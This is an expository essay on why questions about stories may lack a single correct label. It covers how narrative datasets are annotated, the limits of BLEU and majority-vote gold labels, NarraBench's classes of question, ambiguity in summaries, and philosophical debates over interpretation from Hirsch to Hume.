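# Why Stories May Have No Single Correct Label or Rating, and How to Label and Evaluate Generated Narratives

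## Ground truth, labels and the two kinds of story task

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a system. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Consensus Trap* as the "assumed correct labels". The assumption is harmless for many questions, such as whether a photograph shows a bird. But careful readers of the same story often disagree about what it means, which of two other stories it resembles more, and whether it is any good. Over the past decade or so, some researchers have argued that many questions put to annotators have no single correct answer, and that a dataset or test that assumes there is one may measure something other than what its makers intend.

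### How a labelled dataset is made

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe the usual procedure for producing ground truth. Researchers collect the items, which in narrative work are stories or passages, and write a list of permitted labels with instructions for applying them. Annotators, who may be a few experts or a large online crowd, then label the items. Finally, the researchers aggregate the labels that different annotators gave an item into one, most often by majority vote, or by averaging if the labels are numbers. The result is called the item's gold label, or ground truth.

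In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed this procedure for story quality. Five text generators each wrote one story for each of 200 openings from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories, and 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of longer and freer ones, making 2,000 stories in total. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw seven stories at a time: the five generated ones, one by a human, and one that the researchers had spoiled, for instance by shuffling or repeating parts of it. The workers rated each story's overall quality from one to five, taking off points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. The researchers rejected all seven of a worker's ratings if the human story got less than four or the spoiled one more than two, which led them to discard 38.7% of assignments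 for ROCStories and 75.4% for WritingPrompts. They kept five valid ratings for each generated story and used the average as the human judgment.

These choices determine much about the labels before any model is given the data. The deduction rule defines a bad story for the workers. The rejection rule excludes people who click at random, but it would also exclude someone who read the human story carefully and disliked it. Averaging gives a story that everybody rated three the same label as a story rated one, one, three, five and five.

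Researchers then use the gold label twice, first as the target in training and later as the answer key in testing. During training, the model produces an answer for each item, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that its answers move closer to the labels. Afterwards, the researchers run the model on items they had held back and count how often its answers match the gold labels. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give this double role as the reason gold standards exist. If a dataset's labels lean consistently towards one reading, the model learns that bias from the training items and scores higher for reproducing it on the test items, and the score does not show that this has happened.

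### Interpretive and evaluative tasks

Interpretive tasks involve identifying what a given story contains or means. Some require little judgment, such as marking the words that refer to an event, while others require a good deal. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) surveys work that borrows its label schemes from literary theory, including one project that classifies protagonists on eight dimensions, such as wholeness, transparency and closure, and others that label how story-like a text is. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a public competition on narrative similarity, annotators read an anchor story and two candidates and chose the candidate more similar to the anchor. The organisers named several aspects of similarity but gave them no weights, and they acknowledge that the choice remains subjective mainly for that reason.

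News stories raise the same difficulty. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), annotators turned newspaper articles about inflation into graphs, with events as points and the relations between them as arrows. One arrow might show that war increases inflation. Two annotators can disagree about which events matter, what kind of relation connects them and how finely to divide the account, and both graphs can still be plausible.

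In evaluative tasks, annotators judge how good a story is, and the story is now usually machine-generated. The *OpenMEVA* ratings are an example. Other projects divide quality into separate criteria. Yang and Jin (2024), in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, collected the common criteria and identified four as more dependent on personal preference: character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise. Relevance to the prompt and coherence are not among the four. The two kinds of task overlap a little, because a reader must decide what happened in a story before judging whether its plot is coherent. The distinction is still useful because readers can agree about what a story means but disagree about whether it was worth reading.

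### Why story writing has no answer key

Writing a story differs from both because there is no list of permitted answers to choose from. Researchers who wanted a quick automatic score needed something to compare a new story with, and the obvious choice was the story a human had written for the same prompt. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) reports that most research on story generation still relied on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap that came from machine translation and summarisation respectively.

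Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, start from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. Their program counts what share of the candidate's words also occur in a reference translation, then repeats the count for sequences of two, three and four words. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any one reference, so a candidate that consists of "the" seven times scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". The usual form of the score is

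BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences that match, and BP is a penalty that drops below 1 when the candidate is shorter than the reference.

Two sentences from *OpenMEVA* show how BLEU can fail to credit a paraphrase. "He hired an attorney" and "he employed a lawyer" mean the same thing, but they share only "he" and the full stop, so their single-word precision is 0.40. Because they share no two-word sequence, p₂ is zero, which makes the whole BLEU score zero.

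Papineni and colleagues recognized this problem, noting that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They addressed it by using references from several translators and averaging over a large test set, so that accidents of wording cancel out when systems are compared. This is reasonable for translation, where the source sentence determines what every good version must convey, but a story prompt determines very little of the story. Guan and Huang (2020), in *UNION*, observe that one input allows many plausible stories that differ in meaning as well as wording, and a second or third reference would cover only a few more of them.

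Guan and colleagues found almost no correlation between BLEU, which measures word overlap, and their workers' average ratings (−0.02 for ROCStories and −0.05 for WritingPrompts). The workers were mostly penalising plain faults, and after the rejections they agreed with each other fairly well, so differences of taste can hardly explain why word overlap failed even to separate broken stories from sound ones.

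Newer metrics use large language models to rate stories, and Yang and Jin report that these come closer to human judgment. But researchers check such metrics against human ratings, usually averaged ones. They therefore treat those ratings as ground truth for the metric, even though story writing itself has none.

### How the single-answer assumption came into question

Most of the criticism came from outside the study of stories. Aroyo and Welty worked on medical text, where annotators had to say which relation a sentence expresses between two terms, for example that a drug treats a disease. They came to reject seven common beliefs about annotation, which they call myths. The first two are that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. The others are that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per item is enough, that experts do better, that all examples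 count equally, and that labels stay valid forever.

Their evidence is clearest in two sentences about typhus. All their annotators chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment. Another sentence states that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. Some annotators chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". Aroyo and Welty conclude that this disagreement is informative because it indicates that the sentence is vague. They mention in passing that nobody would expect every annotator to interpret a poem identically, and treat this as an extreme case that needs no argument. Their experiments use sentences that look far more factual.

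Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that in many cases more than one answer is correct, and that even when only one is, annotators disagree so often that it is hard to say which. They attribute disagreement to the annotator, the item and the circumstances, since the same person may answer differently on another day. They also note an inconsistency in their own field, where researchers who generate text had long accepted that demanding one gold output makes no sense, while those who analyse text still demanded one gold label.

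*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the usual name for the phenomenon. Human label variation means plausible differences between annotators' labels, which can arise because the item is ambiguous, the question is subjective or several answers are right. Plank distinguishes it from annotation error, in which someone gives a label for an invalid reason such as a lapse of attention, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. Plank still accepts ground truth for questions such as what the capital of Italy is, but argues that it often makes no sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) stress that in practice a set of labels can contain both defensible differences and mistakes. Telling them apart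 is a separate problem.

Cabitza and colleagues developed the criticism into perspectivism, the view that datasets and evaluations should keep annotators' differing judgments instead of merging them into one. They allow a weak form, in which researchers gather many judgments but may still reduce them to a single label at the end. The strong form keeps all the judgments through training and testing. One of their reasons is that a majority label can represent hardly anyone. In a study of emotion recognition that they cite, raters on average agreed with the majority label less than half the time. They acknowledge that using several raters per item costs more, that standard learning methods are designed for one label per item, and that it is harder to tell whether a model works without a unique answer.

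Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and still found methods that treat differences between cultures as random error. They also note that paid annotators report they can lose payment for deviant answers, so some of the consensus in a dataset may come from workers guessing what the requester wants.

### Where the assumption enters narrative research

In *Collapsing Distance*, Huang and Usbeck (2026) apply the criticism to computational work on narrative. At three points in the usual procedure, researchers calculate the distance between two labels or two texts. Huang and Usbeck argue that assuming a single ground truth changes what that distance means at each point.

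The earliest of these is the agreement score. Researchers commonly report how well their annotators agreed, using a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Huang and Usbeck argue that a high score may only show how uniform the annotators' opinions were, whereas anyone who believes in one right reading will take it as proof of reliable labels. Their objection concerns how people interpret the score, since it is calculated from the annotators' separate labels, before any vote combines them.

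Majority labels also affect the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Huang and Usbeck discuss a method that represents each text as a point in space, draws texts with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. With majority labels, two stories end up close together if most annotators put them in the same class, and their positions don't reflect the views of a minority that saw no resemblance.

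The last point is the evaluation metric, because a model might score 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a common accuracy measure, and have learned only to reproduce the dominant reading. Huang and Usbeck take their example of a dubious answer key from a collection of tweets on which annotators agreed poorly. The post "Binge watching #revenge im obsessed" has the gold label "anger", so a model that answered "joy" was marked wrong. The example helps their argument less than it seems to, because the tweet is apparently about a television series. If so, "anger" is probably just a mistake, and better annotation would correct it without anyone giving up the idea of a right answer. Their position paper includes no experiment measuring how much narrative research loses at any of the three points.

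Such a measurement needs data that keeps each annotator's label separate, and little of it exists. Huang and Usbeck write that they know of only five narrative datasets with unmerged labels. Two cover storytelling on social media, one covers the framing of news, one is a general benchmark for narrative understanding, and the fifth is the inflation dataset, which they both worked on. The count is already slightly out of date. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* released every annotator's labels and comments, but it ranked the competing systems by accuracy, which requires one answer per item. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in online arguments, trained models on the full distribution of annotators' ratings for each text, called a soft label.

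Whether narrative research needs to change its methods depends first on whether a given question about a story has one correct answer, and on whether we can tell this from readers' disagreement. If some questions have no single correct answer, it is unclear what an agreement score shows about the labels and what information a majority vote discards. Researchers would also need something to replace the single label, both as a training target and as a scoring key, when the story being judged is new.

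## Which questions about a story have one answer

An answer key can fairly mark a reader wrong for saying that the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* is named Emma. It is much harder to mark a reader's view of what the novel teaches about marriage. Some questions about a story therefore have a ground truth and others don't, and anyone who builds a dataset needs to know which kind they are asking.

### NarraBench's three classes

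In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) drew on narratology, the academic study of how stories work, to list fifty tasks that test whether a language model understands a story. They wrote a sample question for each task and put every task in one of three classes, according to how much they expected good answers to vary.

A deterministic question, such as what a character is called, has a single correct answer. A consensus question, such as what genre a novel belongs to, has a spread of answers with a clear centre. Readers might say "crime", "thriller" or "detective story", but few would say "western". A perspectival question, such as what the moral of a story is or why a character acts, has a spread of answers that also depends on the context.

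| Class | Examples | Tasks out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Who are the characters? Who is speaking? Does this scene come before or after? | 20 |
| Consensus | What is the genre? Who are the main characters? What are the topics? | 11 |
| Perspectival | What is the moral? Why is the character doing this? What caused this event? | 19 |

Of the 50 tasks, 30 lack a single correct answer, though 11 of those have a typical answer. All five tasks about style are perspectival, as are the three about suspense, curiosity and surprise. All five tasks about the order and duration of events are deterministic.

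Hamilton and colleagues also searched for existing benchmarks, which are public tests of how well models do a task. They found 78 that seemed relevant, but only 39 had publicly available data and code. They compared these 39 with their own list on three points: whether the question concerns a passage or the whole story, which class it belongs to, and what form the answer takes. Ten matched on all three points and five matched on none. They estimate that existing benchmarks test only about 27% of the fifty tasks well.

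Most of the benchmarks assume one correct answer per item. The paper puts the number of exceptions at two, but its own table of results lists at least four. The paper classes morals as perspectival, yet both benchmarks it matched to the question of a story's moral have one right answer per item. A model could lose marks on these benchmarks for a moral that a careful reader would defend.

The researchers assigned the classes by their own judgement. They describe their scheme as conceptual, and they did not ask readers the fifty questions to see how much the answers vary. Some placements are debatable. They treat whose eyes we see events through as deterministic, although a narrator's voice and a character's thoughts can blend in a single sentence. They also treat sentence complexity as perspectival, although one could measure it by counting clauses.

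### Hard cases from plot summaries

Only some questions about what happens in a plot have a single answer. Researchers who check summaries have usually asked annotators to say yes or no to whether each statement is faithful to the story. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where that question has no clear answer. A summary of *Pride and Prejudice* that makes Mr Darcy a poor farmer is wrong, because Austen makes him a rich landowner. But at the end of the film *Inception*, the main character spins a top that will fall only if he is in the real world, and the credits roll before we see whether it does. A summary that says the top is about to fall is an interpretation, and viewers will disagree about whether to call it faithful.

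The summaries in their study came from *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit, with three machine-written summaries of each. In one story, a beam of light pulls a man into the night sky, where there are strange figures. One summary describes this as an alien abduction. Many readers find that reasonable, while others point out that the story never mentions aliens.

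The 2025 paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a rewrite. The researchers treat each sentence of a summary as one claim, which may be supported, unsupported, ambiguous, or mere commentary, such as a remark that the story is about love. A language model receives the story, the summary and one claim, with instructions to reword anything that might be subjective, change as few words as possible, and repeat the sentence if nothing needs changing. The claim counts as ambiguous if the model changes it and clear if it doesn't. The number of changed words roughly measures how far the claim was from something everyone could accept. The model can also list its reasons, so a person can see what was at issue. For *Inception*, the rewrite might say that the top wobbles and that we do not see whether it falls.

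Two of the researchers also reviewed all 568 summary sentences by hand and found four sources of ambiguity. A summary may use a word that only partly matches the story's meaning, assume a small detail, leave out an important cause, or state outright what the author only implied or left open. Loose wording was the most common source, and the last, which includes the *Inception* case, was the least common. Most of the disputes therefore arose from how the summary was written, even though the story was clear enough. When annotators disagree about a vague summary sentence, the story itself may not be ambiguous.

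To measure the effect on readers, Subbiah and colleagues had three annotators judge each claim. All three gave the same verdict on 73% of claims in the machine-written summaries and 76% of claims in summaries by graduate students, so human-written summaries have the problem too. The researchers then had a model add the four kinds of ambiguity to clear claims and remove them from ambiguous ones. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the claims meant to be clear and 27% of those meant to be ambiguous, close to the 25% expected if each had answered yes or no by tossing a coin.

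In the main test, annotators saw either an original claim or its rewrite. Agreement was 36% for the originals and 57% for the rewrites, and annotators preferred the rewrite 77% of the time. The 36% figure is low because the test covered only claims that the model had selected for rewriting.

Some of the gain probably came from correcting claims that most readers already thought wrong, rather than from resolving ambiguity. A majority of annotators judged only 20% of the original claims faithful, compared with 89% of the rewrites. The method is also fairly weak at detecting ambiguity. Its best version, which used a 2024 model, matched the researchers' own labels with a balanced accuracy of 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

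When a story really is open, a rewrite leaves the original question unanswered. It replaces the question of what happens to the top with the question of what the film shows, which has a definite answer. That is sensible in a plot summary, but a critic who was asked what the ending means and replied that we do not see the top fall would be avoiding the question. The researchers accept that a summary may state an interpretation outright if its purpose is to interpret.

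### Ruling out wrong answers without finding the right one

For many questions about stories, we can show that some answers are wrong but can't single out one as right. In another story in the dataset, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine. She says yes, and he tells us, "Her heart was mine". One summary describes him as dreaming of finding love on Valentine's Day. The ending rules out this romantic reading, because he stabs her and carves out her heart to eat, but readers can still disagree about what drives him.

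*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes a similar case. One of its 236 questions quotes Othello's lines beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how they demonstrate his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. According to the reference answer, the premise is false because Othello has no suspicions at this point in the play, and "wretch" was then a term of tenderness. This rules out one reading of the speech, but critics can still argue about why Othello says that chaos will return when he stops loving her.

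In his lectures *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, the Italian novelist and scholar Umberto Eco (1990) argues for the general principle that even if no rules identify the best interpretations, there is at least a rule for recognising bad ones. He compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which evidence can refute a theory but never finally establish it. In one of his examples, someone finds a bottle containing a letter, written decades earlier, about a basket of figs. The finder may take it as an allegory or a coded insult and guess at various senders. But the letter still means that there was once a basket of figs, and nobody is entitled to say that it can mean everything.

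Eco argues that we can call an interpretation bad without first knowing what makes one good. A reading can fail because it needs more elaborate assumptions than its rivals or conflicts with other things we know. The nineteenth-century critic Gabriele Rossetti, for example, found Masonic and Rosicrucian symbols in Dante, who died in 1321. Serious scholars accept no document as evidence of Rosicrucian ideas before the seventeenth century, or of Masonic lodges of the kind Rossetti had in mind before the eighteenth. We can therefore reject his reading without ranking the readings that remain. Philosophers disagree about whether more than one of those could be true.

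Scorers can therefore still mark some answers to an interpretive question as wrong. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes that literary scholars make three separate judgements of a model's interpretation. They would check it for identifiable errors, such as invented evidence, then assess how well the evidence supports the reading, and finally say how plausible they find it. Two scholars could then agree that an essay is accurate and well argued but prefer different conclusions. The proposal is untested, and the paper says someone still has to establish whether scholars can make these distinctions reliably.

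Hershcovich and colleagues also point out that interpretations don't always exclude one another. In Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader may connect the image with her approaching death, and another may find gentle comedy in her inspecting heaven with the same practical eye. Both can be right, so they would have experts rate each reading separately. They would ask an expert to divide 100% between the alternatives only when these exclude each other, as with a top that either falls or keeps spinning.

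Sometimes the correct answer is that there are two readings. In another LALA question, one speaker has a lot of backstory to explain and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer must give both meanings to get full credit. Foster and colleagues found that even the strongest of the 17 models they tested struggled with ambiguity.

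The usual form, on which an annotator picks one option, records mixed questions badly. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a form on which annotators mark every option they consider reasonable. The options an annotator marks are called a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: yes alone, no alone, and both. On a form that allows only one choice, an annotator who considers both answers reasonable has to pick one of them.

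Suppose ten viewers must choose between "the top falls", "the top keeps spinning" and "the top explodes", and five choose each of the first two. All ten may have thought that falling and spinning were both reasonable and chosen arbitrarily, or five may have been sure it falls and five sure it doesn't. Response sets, in which viewers mark every answer they find reasonable, would distinguish these cases, because all ten viewers would mark both options in the first case and none would in the second. No one would mark the explosion in either case, so response sets can identify a wrong answer without identifying a single right one. Guerdan and colleagues ran their own experiments on toxic comments, so we don't yet know how well this works for stories.

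### Who decides a question's class

In practice, the people who build a test decide which questions have one answer. Hamilton and colleagues assigned classes based on theory. In the LALA benchmark, the expert who wrote a question also wrote its ideal answer. Where several interpretations were reasonable, the assessors checked whether a response covered the points that this expert thought necessary. A scholar who read the passage differently might have required different points.

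Agreement among readers is not a reliable test of whether a question is open or closed, because readers can agree on a mistake or disagree through carelessness. The annotators in the 2024 study gave almost identical verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1, but still missed the problem with the valentine summary, which Subbiah and colleagues describe as obvious once someone points it out. The 2025 paper attributes much of the remaining disagreement about clear claims to annotator error.

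A better test is to point out the evidence and ask again. Someone who reads the valentine story as romantic should change their mind when reminded of the ending, whereas someone who thinks the top falls already knows that the film ends before showing whether it does. This test can also mislead. When the researchers showed annotators a GPT-4-generated list of possible errors, one false objection convinced them that an accurate summary was wrong.

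Even asking for a character's name, the standard example of a deterministic question, can require interpretation. In one of the Reddit stories, someone says "I'll see you tomorrow" to a stray terrier, with so much feeling in the last word that the dog takes it for his name. A summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The three researchers who acted as expert readers marked this as an error, but the annotators did not. The researchers' reason was that readers are meant to see that the dog has misunderstood. One could defend the summary because this is the only name the dog believes he has.

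### How the class can change

A small change in wording can move a question from one class to another. Hamilton and colleagues class "Who are the characters in the text?" as deterministic and "Who are the main characters in the text?" as consensus. People may dispute what a fable teaches, but the question of which moral a particular edition prints beneath it has one answer. A dataset builder who wants a single answer can often get one by asking a narrower question, but that question may leave out what the builder wanted to learn.

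The same question can also change class depending on how much of the text it covers. NarraBench classifies "What is the setting?" as deterministic for one passage and consensus for the whole story. The same is true of "What attributes does this character have?", presumably because an answer about a whole novel has to select and combine details from many scenes.

A change in the story itself might do the same, and *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) offers some evidence. It collects 633 short openings, each with a sentence containing an ambiguous word. In one, Alice and Jeremy are running out of home-grown fruit, "so they went out for a date". Writers added two endings to each opening, one to favour each meaning of the word. In this example, they either go to a Hawaiian restaurant or find no dates to pick and have to visit a supermarket. At least five people rated how plausible a given meaning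 was with each ending and with no ending, on a scale from one to five.

Adding an ending moved the average rating of a meaning by about 0.80 points, so it clearly affected how people read the word. Yet raters did not disagree significantly less when a story had an ending. This may seem to show that endings don't reduce disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because Gehring and Roth deliberately kept endings that left the word's meaning unsettled. Some endings did resolve the ambiguity, and in those stories one added sentence was enough to give the question a single answer.

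Their data also include a story without an ending, for which all the raters agreed that the question was open. Emma has had an overwhelming week and finally decides to do something about it. The ambiguous sentence is "She took three shots that day." When asked how plausible it was that the shots were small drinks of liquor, every rater chose three, the middle of the scale.

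## Does disagreement among readers show that no answer is correct?

Critics of the single gold label usually start from the fact that careful readers disagree. To conclude from this that a question has no uniquely correct answer, they need something like the following argument:

1. Competent, attentive readers persistently disagree about the question.
2. Neither error nor vague instructions explain the disagreement.
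3. No further fact settles which reader is right.
4. So no answer is uniquely correct.

Papers in machine learning often leave out premise 3. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), whose test case is emotional support by AI systems, cites a dozen works on low agreement between annotators, then cites Aroyo and Welty for the view that subjective domains have no single ground truth. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies perspectivism to political science, notes that annotators disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses, and infers that ground truth is less stable than people assume. The case of diagnosis shows that this inference is too quick.

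### Disagreement about matters of fact

Suppose two experienced doctors study the same blurred scan, and one sees a tumour while the other sees scar tissue. Both have looked carefully and understand the question, and they still disagree after talking it over. Yet the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and a biopsy could show which. The disagreement shows only that the scan is hard to read.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths and distinguishes it from disagreement, which also occurs over facts. The paper attributes factual disagreement to misunderstanding or drifting attention, but neither explains why the two doctors disagree.

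The argument therefore depends on what "error" means in premise 2. If it means a lapse, such as skipping a paragraph, the premise is true of the doctors and the conclusion is still false. If it means any false belief, anyone who asserts the premise is already assuming that neither reader believes anything false, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. The narrower meaning is the useful one, and researchers can test for lapses, for instance by asking annotators to explain their labels.

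This leaves premise 3 to support the conclusion. If no fact settles a question, no answer to it is uniquely correct, even if every reader gives the same one. When good readers have seen the same passages and heard each other's reasons but still disagree, their disagreement is some evidence that no fact settles the question. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there may be a fact that nobody can find. For example, an author might have written down what a story means in a notebook and later burned it.

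### Are the ghosts real?

Philosophers often discuss premise 3 using Henry James's short novel *The Turn of the Screw* (1898). In Stubbs's (2008) summary, a gentleman hires an inexperienced young governess to look after his orphaned nephew and niece at a country house. She starts to see apparitions and becomes convinced that they are ghosts, but she cannot persuade the housekeeper and sometimes questions her own sanity. Stubbs thinks readers can agree on this much, although they have published conflicting interpretations of the story since it appeared.

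According to Nazari and Taghvaeishahroodi, the critic Wayne Booth sorted those interpretations into three groups. "Straight" readers believe the governess and read a ghost story. "Ironic" readers distrust her. "Mazed" readers think the story itself rules out any single interpretation.

The ironic readers Edna Kenton and Edmund Wilson emphasized a scene by a lake, in which the governess sees the ghost of her predecessor, Miss Jessel, and the housekeeper does not. A reply in Partisan Review (1949) points out that ghosts in literature have always been able to appear to some people and not to others. It adds that James had a reason to use this convention here, because it makes the struggle over the children more tense. Both sides know the scene and can explain it, so premises 1 and 2 seem to hold. The remaining question is whether anything else could settle the dispute.

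In philosophy, monism is the view that a work has only one correct interpretation, and pluralism is the view that it can have several. The American critic E. D. Hirsch is a leading monist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Art and Interpretation*, he argued in 1967 that the words of a work often allow more than one meaning, and that the author's intention determines which one is correct. The intended meaning must be one that the words can carry.

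Hirsch has a good argument based on irony. When Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet that appears to attack Protestants outside the Church of England, many readers took it as sincere. Hirsch holds that only Defoe's intention makes it ironic. The anti-intentionalist philosopher Monroe Beardsley replied that an ironic text must at least make it possible for readers to understand it as ironic.

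Hirsch can also explain why interpretations vary so much. He distinguishes a work's meaning from its significance, which is how the work relates to readers' own concerns. Someone who connects *The Turn of the Screw* with the way Victorian employers treated governesses is discussing its significance, and no number of such connections would change its meaning.

On Hirsch's view, the ghosts are real in the story if James meant them to be, but each side has found support in James's preface. A post on the Cambridge Blog, which holds that Wilson got the story wrong, quotes James's description of the spirits as "goblins, elves, imps, demons". Kenton quoted James's remark that the story was "an amusette to catch those not easily caught", and took it to hint that careless readers would believe in the ghosts. Ambiguity in a story still doesn't prove pluralism. Hirsch could reply that mixed evidence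 about an intention doesn't show that there was none, or that James intended to leave the matter open, in which case the mazed readers have the one correct interpretation.

### Replies to Hirsch

William Wimsatt and Beardsley had already attacked the appeal to the author's intention in 1946. They argued that if an author succeeded in putting the intended meaning into the work, we can find it there without letters or interviews. If the author failed, they argued, letters and interviews are evidence only of a plan that the work does not carry out.

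Defenders of intention answer that this dilemma overlooks works whose words support two meanings equally well. In such a work, the author may have succeeded in meaning one of them, and we might need outside evidence to know which. Even if the dilemma succeeds, it does not establish premise 3, because the text could still determine the correct interpretation without the author's private testimony. Beardsley himself thought that in most cases attention to a work's coherence would eventually leave one correct interpretation, so one can reject Hirsch's view and remain a monist.

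Other critics of Hirsch's approach went further. The French critic Roland Barthes argued in his 1967 essay "The Death of the Author" that tying a text to its author limits its meaning. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer found something absurd in the idea of one correct interpretation, because readers always understand a text from within their own time and tradition. The American critic Stanley Fish argued that communities of readers bring their own strategies to a text, so that they "do not decode poems, they make them". *The Debate between Monism and Pluralism* (2005), a chapter on the theory of interpretation, describes Hirsch's, Gadamer's and Fish's positions.

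Gadamer's point explains why readers differ, but a monist can accept it, since the two doctors also bring different training to the scan. Fish's view would make premise 3 true, because it implies that the text provides no basis for agreement. But the view has two problems. First, if two communities make two different poems, their members are no longer disagreeing about the same one. Second, readers do seem able to correct their mistakes by checking the text. Someone who wrongly remembers the housekeeper seeing Miss Jessel by the lake will usually admit the error after rereading the scene.

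Hypothetical intentionalists think a work means whatever a well-informed audience would most reasonably suppose the author intended, given public evidence. Value-maximising theorists think we should look for the readings that make a work most rewarding, within the limits of convention and perhaps historical context. They usually expect to find several, as critics have with Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. The theories would give different weight to a newly found private letter in which James wrote that the governess was mad.

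| Theory | What determines the meaning | Does the letter settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch's intentionalism | The author's intention, if the words can carry it | Yes |
| Wimsatt and Beardsley's anti-intentionalism | The text and the conventions for reading it | No |
| Hypothetical intentionalism | An informed audience's best guess from public evidence | No |
| Value-maximising theory | Whatever makes the work most rewarding, within limits | Only if the intended feature is part of the work's identity |

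So whether any further fact settles the question depends on which theory of meaning is right, and philosophers still dispute that. Someone who labels the ghost question "no correct answer" takes a side in that dispute, and so does someone who labels it "deluded governess".

### Can contradictory readings both be right?

Pluralists often illustrate their view with readings that don't conflict. *The Debate between Monism and Pluralism* points out that a feminist reading of Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms* does not refute a structuralist one, because the two critics have different aims and methods. The disagreement about the ghosts is a harder case, because one reader believes that they exist in the story and another believes that they don't. These claims contradict each other, so they cannot both be true.

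The American philosopher Joseph Margolis answers that interpretations are plausible rather than true. A plausible interpretation must fit the features of the work that anyone can describe and follow some established way of interpreting. Two contradictory readings can both meet these conditions.

But plausibility alone doesn't establish pluralism. A detective may find two suspects equally plausible and still be sure that only one of them did it. Margolis therefore also needs his claim that no clear line separates what is in a work from what an interpreter reads into it. If he is right, there may be no independent content for the plausible readings to be true of. A monist will answer that even if the line is blurred, some things can be clearly in the work and others clearly read into it.

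Other pluralists hold that interpretations can be true, but only relative to an aim or framework. The ghosts are real if we read the book as a ghost story, and not if we read it as a study of delusion. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that Kenton and her opponents were describing the results of two ways of reading, when they thought they were arguing about the same story.

Goldman (2021) suggests in *Artistic interpretation* that a critic might choose one framework over another because interpretations give priority to different artistic values, and he regards the choice between these values as a matter of taste. The novelist Brad Leithauser, quoted in The Dish's *Ambiguous Horror* (2012), first read James's story as a tale of terror and later as the portrait of a mind breaking down. He now thinks the story is greater than either reading and that attempts to solve it diminish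 it. He refuses to choose between the readings because of a judgement about quality, that the story is better left open.

*The Debate between Monism and Pluralism* attributes part of the disagreement between monists and pluralists to two different points of view. From the outside, an interpretation is an event in a particular culture, and we would expect other cultures to produce different ones. But the person who offers an interpretation is also performing an act and must be ready to defend it. A researcher looking at a table of labels naturally takes the outside view, while each annotator may think the others are wrong. The chapter explains well how critics can hold both views, but the distinction doesn't settle whether an interpretation is correct, such as whether the ghosts in a story are real.

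### Is one story better than another?

Goldman's argument makes interpretation depend partly on taste, so we also need to know whether questions of taste have correct answers. Suppose Anna prefers plain prose and Ben prefers ornate prose. They read two well-made stories about the same events, one in each style. Anna gives the plain story five out of five and the ornate one three, and Ben does the reverse. Both have read widely and paid attention. Premise 3 holds here only if no fact makes either of them wrong.

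In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argues that some people judge works better than others. He takes seriously the common view that feelings cannot be wrong because they don't represent anything outside themselves, but he thinks we abandon it when two works differ greatly in quality. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. Hume's good judge has strong sense, delicate perception and practice, has compared many works, and is free from prejudice. He takes the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of such judges, who are rare.

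Hume makes an exception to the judges' authority for differences that come from temperament, and Anna and Ben's disagreement is almost exactly of this kind. Young readers may prefer Ovid and older ones Horace, and "Simplicity is affected by one; ornament by another." Hume calls such preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them.

Hume limits this exception by saying that a critic who approves of only one style and condemns the rest is in error. Anna is blameless if she gave the ornate story a three because she enjoyed it less, but wrong if she thinks all ornate writing is bad. Ben can also be wrong, because Hume thought simplicity better than excessive ornament, according to the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hume's Aesthetics*. A rating of three could express any of these attitudes.

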